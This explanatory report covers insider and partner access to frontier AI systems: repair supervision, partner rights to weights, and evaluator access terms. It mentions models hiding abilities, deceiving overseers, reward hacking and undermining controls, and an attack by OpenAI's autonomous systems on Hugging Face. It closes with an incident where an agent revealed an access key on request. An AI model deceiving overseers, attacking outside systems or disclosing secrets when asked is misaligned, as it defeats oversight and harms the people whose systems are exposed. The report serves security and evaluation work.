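NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, covers maintenance staff in control MA-5. An organisation must keep a list of authorised maintenance companies or people, check that anyone working unescorted has the required authorisation, and assign supervisors to everyone else. The supervisors must have the required authorisation and the technical competence to oversee the work.

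Many of Microsoft's digital escorts couldn't follow the work of the engineers they supervised, which shows why MA-5 needs its competence requirement. But each organisation decides how much competence is enough. MA-5 is also mandatory mainly for federal systems, so an AI developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore it.

Two optional additions to MA-5 are more demanding. The first covers repairs by people without the required clearance, and NIST includes it in its baseline for the most sensitive federal systems. Before the repair starts, the organisation must clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its drives, or find another safeguard if it can't. Removing access to the data protects it better than watching the technician closely, because there is nothing left to copy. The second addition extends the authorisation requirement to cleaners and building engineers who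 work near the machines without an escort, but NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard baselines.

### Escorts, cages, seals and shredders

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how to protect AI systems from the most capable states, proposes stricter supervision. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would require two authorised people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort. A supplier's engineer would need a continuous escort with that clearance, and someone would have to log everything the engineer did.

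Salaries shouldn't be the main obstacle to supervising repairs. Suppose a site has one hardware failure an hour, each repair takes an hour, and two cleared people watch every repair. That comes to 336 hours of supervision a week, or between eight and nine full-time workers. A company running a billion-dollar data centre can afford them. It may struggle more to find people who understand the repairs, are willing to spend their days watching them, and can pass the vetting. The company could also leave broken machines switched off and repair them in batches, though expensive chips would then sit idle.

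Two people can still collude, or one can stop paying attention after months of uneventful repairs. Pairing people from different employers and rotating the pairs would help. But even an attentive pair can't tell by looking whether a replacement memory module is genuine, so the developer also has to control where spare parts come from and who stores them.

Locked cages, which are common in colocation sites, keep out other tenants and their contractors, but not technicians who need the key to do their work. Cables may also run outside the cage, and site operators usually want a spare key for emergencies such as fires and leaks.

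Seals on server cases can reveal that someone has opened one, if somebody checks the seals and compares their numbers with the repair records. But technicians must break seals every day for legitimate repairs. A technician who carries spare seals can open a server during an authorised repair and reseal it, and the records will look correct. The SL5 draft proposes building stronger protection into the AI chips, which might erase their secrets when they detect tampering. A false alarm could then interrupt an expensive training run.

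The draft also calls for inspecting critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, and for testing a sample of AI chips before the buyer accepts them. Sampling is a good way to find a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss sabotage limited to a few chips. If an attacker altered five chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the buyer examined 100 at random, the buyer would have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

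Destroying failed drives on site means that no courier, repair depot or recycler handles them. Google says it wipes retired drives and, if wiping fails, shreds them on its own premises. The person who runs the shredder can still steal a drive and record it as destroyed, so a second person should match the serial numbers immediately before destruction. The shredder also has to suit the drive, because one designed for magnetic disks can leave the small memory chips in a solid-state drive intact.

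Stricter network limits could increase the number of drives that people carry. The SL5 draft limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights and requires encrypted physical media for larger transfers. This makes remote theft much harder, but each drive needs a trustworthy courier and someone to account for it afterwards.

### Which measures exist today

Guards, locked racks, visitor logs and escorts are ordinary practice at commercial data centres, but the permanent two-person rule and the self-erasing AI chips are proposals. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach its standard by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, but according to the draft, being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement also doesn't show that either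 company's data centres already work this way.

The draft is also incomplete on repairs. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, and adds nothing to MA-5 or the rules on disposing of drives. Later versions are supposed to build on existing government baselines, so they would probably include both.

Other standards are at a similar stage. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft leaves building security, supply chains and staff to separate work. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, published principles for data centres that month and plans to add detailed advice on physical security. A NIST (2026) workshop agenda lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. For now, developers have to adapt general standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security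 Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven one.

Technical protection against a dishonest technician is further off. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders and experts to rank what the field most needed. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which the paper describes as something to design and build, came eighth in importance. In the meantime, the easiest improvement may be to let fewer people in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends limiting access to buildings and computer clusters to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it.

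### Rented sites and building crews

A developer that rents its computers can't apply these rules directly. At the large site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle leased them and installed the servers, and OpenAI used the computing power. Each company has its own suppliers, so an electrician working next to a rack may be employed by a subcontractor OpenAI has never dealt with, under security terms it never saw.

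Fast construction adds to the problem because operators often start using one hall while crews are still building the next, as happened at Abilene in 2025. Construction brings in large numbers of temporary workers whose employers need them quickly, and one more stranger can easily go unnoticed among hundreds. The SL5 draft would extend security requirements to subcontractors and call for checks on suppliers two or three steps from the developer. It is hard to see how a developer could check that many companies properly during a rushed build.

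A physical barrier between finished and unfinished halls, with separate entrances and no shared keys, would be easier to enforce. The developer could also inspect each hall after the builders leave and load no weights until it has changed the locks and the initial passwords. Each week of delay would leave a hall of expensive chips idle, so the developer would be strongly tempted to skip the inspection.

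## What may a strategic partner's engineers see and use?

A developer can send away a builder or a repair technician, because neither has a right to use its models. A strategic partner's contract may entitle its engineers to use those models, and the partner may have paid billions of dollars for that right. If the developer stops trusting one of these engineers, it can ask the partner to replace that person, but it usually can't cut off the whole company without breaking the contract.

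The partner may also be a competitor. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing large partner, now builds its own frontier models. Microsoft's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), describes many of its AI competitors as current or potential partners.

This makes misuse harder to define. A support agent who sells customer records is plainly breaking the rules, but a Microsoft engineer who uses an OpenAI technique to improve a Microsoft model might be breaking them or might be doing what the licence allows. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which without reading the contract.

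### Use, weights and know-how

A partner's access can take several forms, and they differ most in how easily the developer can end them.

| What the partner has | What its engineers can do | How the developer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A right to use the model | Send it prompts and build products on it | Disable the accounts, once the contract allows |
| A usable copy of the weights | Run, alter and copy the model without the developer | Demand deletion, or withhold the decryption key if the developer controls it |
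| Know-how about training | Build other models with the same methods | No reliable way |

A company can have a model's weights, knowledge of how the model was trained, or a legal right to use either, without having all three. The Mistral client whose employee leaked Miqu had the weights but presumably knew little about how Mistral had trained the model. A cloud provider may store encrypted weights that it has no right to use and, if the controls work, cannot read. A partner may also have a legal right to weights or research that its engineers have never asked to see.

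### From the first licence to October 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and in 2020 announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Microsoft later gained broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

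Until October 2025, only OpenAI could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early, which could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. OpenAI therefore had a drastic way to withdraw Microsoft's access. Microsoft also couldn't pursue AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

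OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025 (summarised in OpenAI, 2025) and amended it in April 2026. The table compares the terms that affect what Microsoft's engineers may see and use.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive rights that stopped at AGI | Rights through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
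| Confidential research methods | Rights that stopped at AGI | Rights until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Weights, architecture, and code for running and fine-tuning models | OpenAI said in 2023 that Microsoft received weights | Microsoft keeps its rights | Not mentioned |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | Not mentioned |
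| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not without OpenAI | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's IP before AGI | Not mentioned |

The October agreement sets an earlier end date for research IP, which OpenAI defines as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. Research IP excludes model weights, architecture, inference code (which runs a finished model) and fine-tuning code (which trains it further), and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. They are roughly what a company needs to run a model on its own machines and adapt it, but not to train the next one from scratch.

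OpenAI's public summary doesn't make clear how long Microsoft's rights to unreleased models last. It counts models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, yet says that research IP doesn't include weights. If that exclusion covers the weights of internal models, Microsoft's right to them could last beyond 2030. If OpenAI instead treats the whole model, weights included, as research IP, the right ends with the other research rights. The full contract may be clearer, but it hasn't been published. The difference could matter a great deal because a developer's unreleased models can be its most capable ones.

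OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own, because an expert panel must verify that AGI has been reached. Even if the panel verified AGI tomorrow, Microsoft would lose only its right to the research methods and would keep its rights to models and products through 2032. OpenAI also gave up protection by letting Microsoft pursue AGI by itself while keeping access to OpenAI's IP.

### What is in force now

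The October terms didn't change for some months. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the announcements didn't alter those terms.

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI published the same terms for the amendment of 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products still runs through 2032, but OpenAI may now license the same IP to others and sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of technical progress. Microsoft kept its stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

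Neither company mentioned research methods, weights or the panel in April. An amendment normally keeps the terms it doesn't change, so the October terms on these subjects probably still apply. But OpenAI's payments used to continue until the panel verified AGI, and the April deal removed that condition. The companies described the amendment as a simplification, and they may have dropped the panel altogether. In that case, the public doesn't know when Microsoft's right to the research methods ends.

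*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported on 28 July that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership "again". The main change it describes, the end of exclusivity, dates from April, so the article looks more like a late account of the April amendment than evidence of another.

In 2023 OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its most capable models to anyone outside the company except Microsoft. It doesn't seem to have published an update, and its use of cloud companies has changed since. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes a 2025 deal to run OpenAI's services on Google's cloud, and a February 2026 deal that made AWS the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Running a model in another company's data centre puts the model's weights there in some form, but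 it doesn't give Google or Amazon a licence like Microsoft's, and neither company seems to have announced one.

Microsoft's engineers clearly do more with OpenAI's models than send prompts. In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and reduce the cost of running them. In July it said that Maia 200, a chip it designed, was running both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Running a model on a new kind of chip requires adapting the model's software and loading the weights onto the chip. Microsoft's engineers probably did much of this work, since they know the chip best.

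That is good evidence that OpenAI's weights run on hardware Microsoft controls, but it doesn't show how many people at Microsoft can read or copy them. A small team could test the chip with made-up weights of the right shape, then load the real ones in encrypted form. Neither company has said how many Microsoft staff have access or whether the weights are protected this way.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

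Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell its Claude models through their clouds. They also build competing models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), published the day after Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the two companies' expected stakes after the offering.

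The lack of votes limits Amazon's and Google's influence over Anthropic as shareholders, but what their engineers can see depends on the commercial contracts and technical controls. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the S-1. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, along with a chip lease, but no agreement to host or license Claude. The financing agreements are heavily redacted, omitting details such as prices, revenue targets and computing capacity. Anthropic may describe some hosting terms in the prospectus itself, but the listed contracts don't show whether either partner has a right to the weights or the training methods.

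Neither partner seems to have announced a licence like Microsoft's, but both may still hold the weights in practice. AWS's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, has described copying a supplier's software into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and the supplier can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts away from the model's developer, but it also means the developer can't monitor its own model there and has to rely on AWS's controls over AWS's staff.

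Know-how can reach partners without a formal research licence too. A January 2025 staff report from the FTC, the US competition regulator, looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and found that such partnerships give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others may not be able to get. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says this includes information about models, development methods, customers and revenue, and that the providers could use it to develop rival products. The report is almost two years old, and its finding about access isn't evidence that anyone copied a method.

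Some of this sharing is hard to avoid. If Anthropic wants Amazon to design a chip that runs Claude faster, it has to tell Amazon's engineers something about the calculations Claude performs. A skilled engineer can infer parts of a model's architecture from the sizes of those calculations and the pattern of data moving between chips. Anthropic could supply a simplified test program instead, but the chip might then suit the real model less well.

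Ending the partnership would also be expensive for Anthropic. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS through April 2036, and cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo puts revenue for that half at $16.3 billion, so the marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion. A developer this dependent on a partner can insist that the partner dismiss a dishonest engineer, but its threat to leave wouldn't be very credible.

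Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google would lose a large investment and a major customer if a leak ruined the company, so they too have a reason to restrict access. But an individual engineer with debts or a grudge may not care about the value of their employer's shares.

### Mistral on machines that nobody outside can reach

In July 2026 Microsoft announced a partnership to offer Mistral's models on its Sovereign Cloud, a service for governments and companies that want more control over their data. Customers can run the models in Microsoft's public cloud, on machines they control, or in environments with no outside connection.

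The last option suits a defence ministry, but it removes most of the developer's means of control. Mistral can't contact the customer's machines, so the key manager has to run inside the customer's building, and Mistral can't remotely withhold a key, watch for unusual activity or disable an account. If the customer's administrators can read the weights, one of them could copy and post them, as happened with Miqu.

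The harm from a leak depends on whether the model's weights are already public. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a leak of those would not harm it. If the weights are secret, the developer would want hardware that keeps them encrypted even from the customer, and a licence that expires unless someone renews it in person. Someone with enough time alone with the machine might still defeat both protections, because researchers demonstrated cheap attacks on memory encryption in 2025.

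### Protections a developer can ask for

Before signing, a developer can negotiate protections with a strategic partner that would make little sense for a cleaning company or a help desk. The published summaries of Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI mention very few. The October summary mentions limits on computing power for one use of OpenAI's IP and "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI. Neither company has said whether the contract includes lists of approved staff, separate teams, audits or deletion.

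A named-person list limits access to people the developer has approved. Microsoft had about 77,000 employees in product research and development in June 2026, so a list of 50 would cover roughly one in 1,500 of them. The list should also include any system administrators, managers and partner's own contractors who might be able to open the same files.

Even a few people with access at the partner add to the developer's risk of a leak. In Nevo's illustration, 50 people with access create a 64 percent chance of at least one leak. Another 50 at the partner would raise it to 87 percent. Each company could truthfully report that only 50 of its people had access, so the developer should set a single limit covering both companies.

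A partner can separate engineers who see the developer's secrets from colleagues who build the partner's own models. This is easiest when the two groups have different managers, offices and code, and harder when some work serves both. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and its own on Maia 200 chips, so a chip engineer who helped with both could use what they learned from one to speed up the other. Microsoft could assign different people to each, but it would then need more specialists and lose part of the benefit of sharing a chip. Separation also doesn't cover the executives who oversee both teams and decide what each should try next.

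A contract can ban a partner from using the developer's secrets in rival models, but the ban is hard to enforce. If the partner trains its model on outputs from the developer's model, it may reproduce odd phrases or mistakes that reveal the copying. But if the partner copies a better method of cleaning data, this leaves no such trace, and the partner's researchers could plausibly have discovered the method themselves.

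Microsoft's October agreement with OpenAI instead requires Microsoft to keep its models below certain compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared it. An auditor can estimate a model's training compute from the number of chips and the length of training, so a threshold is easier to check than a ban on using ideas. But OpenAI described the thresholds as far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they leave room for a very capable competitor.

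A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. RAND cites a rate of progress that halves the necessary computing power about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold set in October 2025 would by October 2027 allow a model that would have needed eight times the computing power when the companies signed. The companies haven't published the threshold figures or said whether they adjust them.

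Audit rights let the developer check whether the partner is keeping these promises. An auditor can compare the list of approved people with the access logs, look for copies of the weights outside the agreed machines, and interview the separated teams. But logs don't record conversations. A developer may also hesitate to accuse a partner that supplies its computers and owns a large share of the company. For that reason, an independent auditor who works on a fixed schedule would probably find more than one the developer must send in whenever it suspects a problem.

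### Can deletion undo what an engineer has learned?

Contracts often require each side to return or delete confidential material when the contract ends. This can work reasonably well for model weights if the partner could decrypt them only inside protected hardware, with a key that the developer controls. The developer can then destroy the key to make the partner's files unreadable. If the partner's engineers have handled ordinary copies, the developer has to trust them to find and delete every copy on backups, test servers and portable drives. A partner that fine-tuned the model will also have altered versions, and it may have trained smaller models on the original's answers. The contract should name these models too, because a clause that covers only the original weights would let the partner keep them.

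Deleting research files is much less effective. Suppose a partner's engineer reads that a developer tried ten ways of teaching a model to correct its own mistakes, and that only one worked. The licence ends, and the partner deletes every copy of the report. A month later the engineer joins the partner's own model team and suggests starting with that method. The partner can then skip the nine failed experiments, even though nobody kept a file or copied any code.

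The engineer may not be acting dishonestly, because people can't easily separate what they learned from a confidential report from what they would have tried anyway. Some technology contracts therefore include a residuals clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without consulting the documents. Such a clause protects honest engineers from lawsuits over ordinary experience, but it can give away the most valuable part of an algorithmic secret short enough to remember. There is no public information on whether Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI contains one, or what either company's engineers may do with remembered methods after the research rights expire.

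A waiting period would help more than deletion. The partner could agree that anyone who has read the developer's research won't work on competing models for a period such as a year. At the rate RAND cites, the best methods would by then need only about a third of the computing power for the same result, so the knowledge of an engineer who had learned nothing new would be noticeably out of date. But some ideas last much longer. The transformer is still useful years after its invention, so a one-year wait would have done little to protect it. Waiting periods also keep scarce specialists from the work they do best, so the partner will want to be paid for agreeing to one.

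A developer still negotiating its first partnership can avoid much of the problem by sharing less at the start. Engineers who adapt a model to a new chip need its architecture and perhaps its weights, but they don't need the training recipe or the record of failed experiments. OpenAI has already granted Microsoft rights to its research methods, and if the October terms still apply, those rights will also cover new methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030 ends.

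## On what terms do outside evaluators get access before release?

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. The developer gives them sensitive access even though, unlike a strategic partner that wants the model to succeed, they are looking for faults and may publish something embarrassing. The developer usually chooses the evaluators and sets most of their terms, so a restriction may protect its secrets, limit criticism of it, or do both.

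### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. At AL1 ("black-box" access), evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but learn very little else. AL2 ("grey-box" access) adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information, which might include the developer's own test results. AL3 ("white-box" access) adds a full view of the internals, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information.

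The paper suggests AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. It is partly an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

The table applies the levels to particular forms of access. The risks listed for reasoning text and on-site work are inferences.

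| Form of access | Level | What it adds to an evaluation | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | AL1 | Evidence of how the product will behave | The model's existence, abilities and launch date |
| Reduced safeguards | AL1 | Separates what the model can't do from what it refuses to do | Use of a model that will assist an attack; ways around the safeguards |
| Raw reasoning text | AL1 | Signs that the model is hiding an ability or planning to deceive | Text that a rival could train its own model on |
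| Probabilities for each possible next token | AL2 | More precise results from the same number of tests | Details of the model's size and architecture |
| Full view of internal activations, and further training | AL3 | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Detailed knowledge of the model, or the weights if the evaluator holds a copy |
| On-site work | Any | Documents, training records and conversations with staff | Algorithmic insights and company plans |

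If a model refuses to write a computer virus, evaluators can't tell whether it is able to write one. They therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has reduced safeguards and answers any request. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use this access to plan a cyberattack.

Next-token probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. Before choosing a token, a model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every set of 100,000 scores is then a weighted sum of the same 4,096 underlying sets. An evaluator who collects 5,000 sets of scores will find that only about 4,096 are independent, which reveals the length of the internal list. The developer can make this harder by returning probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

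A developer can grant even white-box access without handing over the weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators request particular analyses through an interface.

On-site work lets evaluators see more but makes it harder to take files away, because they use the developer's computers. They can still remember a training method. Six evaluators add little to the risk if several hundred employees already know the same things and the evaluators are equally trustworthy. But evaluators often work for several rivals. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an evaluator could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another.

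Time also limits what evaluators can find. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Evaluators with only a few days can run tests they have already built, but they probably can't design new ones to investigate an odd result. Longer evaluations take more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch.

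### What an ordinary testing contract says

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review.

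The contract defines confidential information broadly, covering the output of any model, or version of a model, that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If a tester found that an early version deceived its users, and OpenAI retrained the model before launch, the tester would still need permission to publish the finding after the launch. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the public never used that version, but if such findings went unpublished, outsiders would struggle to learn how often these problems arise during development.

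The agreement's terms are also confidential. A tester bound by that clause couldn't tell readers how its work was restricted unless OpenAI agreed, so readers might assume that a brief report was unrestricted.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result, but a tester who relies on repeat business might still hesitate to annoy the company.

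Similar approval rules applied when METR reviewed several companies at once in early 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could include in the public version.

### Evaluators inside the developer

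Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. A model can cause harm while the company is using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The paper's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The problem arose well before the point when outsiders usually test a model.

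According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise and was the first to announce a working arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said in October that a team from METR had started getting employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

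OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the two programmes. The OpenAI column names the assessor where a term comes from that assessor's own agreement.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | In place since October 2026 | Apollo Research, four months; Transluce, six weeks from early December |
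| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models and records, according to the task |
| Devices | Anthropic's equipment, in its offices | A secure on-site environment; OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices |
| Payment | Evaluators shouldn't depend on Anthropic financially | Transluce accepts none, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
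| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but in Apollo Research's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports from Apollo Research and one from Transluce, with nothing in Transluce's about internal-only models |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators shouldn't hold Anthropic shares | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |
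| Disagreements | METR could disclose redactions in its November assessment | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, then to a board committee |

Some details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Boero reported that the company can't block METR's conclusions.

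OpenAI's four assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI also plan a separate test of the systems that monitor models.

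Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still find serious problems, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, so outsiders should probably not rely on it as an independent check.

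OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods among its protocols. These normally make an evaluator wait before taking a job with a competitor or the company under review. The wait gives evaluators less reason to be lenient with a possible employer and allows some secrets to go out of date. It may also deter good candidates, because few people have the skills for this work and most of the jobs are at AI companies.

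### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November, gives the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task intended). It will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning text, selected tests and many past transcripts, and it can use some of its own tools.

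OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could also use them to exclude a persistent critic. Transluce could reduce this risk by reporting how many of its nominees OpenAI rejected.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected its conclusions. It says its access is not "employee-like". It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two organisations haven't settled the details.

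The most important restriction is that Transluce may study an internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If that model behaves much worse than the released ones, the public won't find out from the report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the same organisation.

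Developers have a legitimate reason to keep internal models secret, since rivals can use a description of one to infer which methods are working. OpenAI could protect most of that information by letting Transluce publish a finding without naming the model or describing its abilities. For example, Transluce could report that one tested model deceived its overseers in 5 percent of trials. Readers might guess that the model was unreleased, but they would learn little about how OpenAI built it.

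### Redaction in practice

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of redaction after an evaluator has had deep access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

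METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The subject probably made heavy redaction more likely. The best evidence that a company's research is speeding up may be the methods and results that competitors most want. Assessing whether a model helps people make biological weapons would raise different security concerns but might reveal less about how the company trains its models.

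METR's assessment is also weak evidence about how the October terms will work. A right to redact any non-public information sounds broader than the power over certain sensitive findings that EconoTimes described, and the assessment may have begun under an earlier agreement. But the assessment shows that an evaluator whose report isn't subject to a veto can still be unable to publish most of its best evidence. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it themselves.

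### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI test models for their governments. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so access depended on the companies' cooperation.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions as well as the final launch candidates, so they had a chance to spot a problem while the company could still retrain the model.

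In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with third-party suppliers. The extracts don't show whether a government institute also needs written approval before it publishes, or what happens if it wants to warn ministers about a model. It would be strange for a government to need the developer's permission to pass on a warning, so the institute's agreements with developers presumably make some allowance for this.

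UK AISI's reasons to test include a launch, significant changes to a system after release, and outside developments that give people new ways to use an existing model. Testing after release requires continuing access, or at least a quick way to restore it, so a week with the final version before launch wouldn't be enough.

Government testers can face stronger personal penalties for a leak. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and requires the government to dismiss anyone convicted. These penalties should reassure developers somewhat about deliberate leaks, but they do little to prevent careless ones or to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a government laboratory.

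### How METR guards what it receives

METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". METR says that, as of February 2026, only researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about its abilities, the timetable and which developer built it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the room knows the developer.

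METR puts new staff through background and reference checks, then trains them individually, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions. The training addresses elicitation, the friendly questioning that RAND's experts considered easy even for amateurs. METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title that may appear on a screen outside the room, or a bet on a public forecasting site that could reveal inside knowledge. Confirming that METR doesn't have one company's model may also help a listener work out whose model it does have.

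Technical limits support these rules. Only the researchers assigned to a model can send it prompts or read its output. METR allows access to most services only from approved devices, and staff must sign in with phishing-resistant credentials. It also keeps a record of slips and near misses to learn from them.

The separation between projects limited the damage when an attacker stole an access key in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers had built an app with mostly AI-written code and ran it on a personal cloud server. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the check and left the app open to the internet for several days. The attacker got the key, which the app's AI agent used to reach a developer's models, by asking the agent to reveal it.

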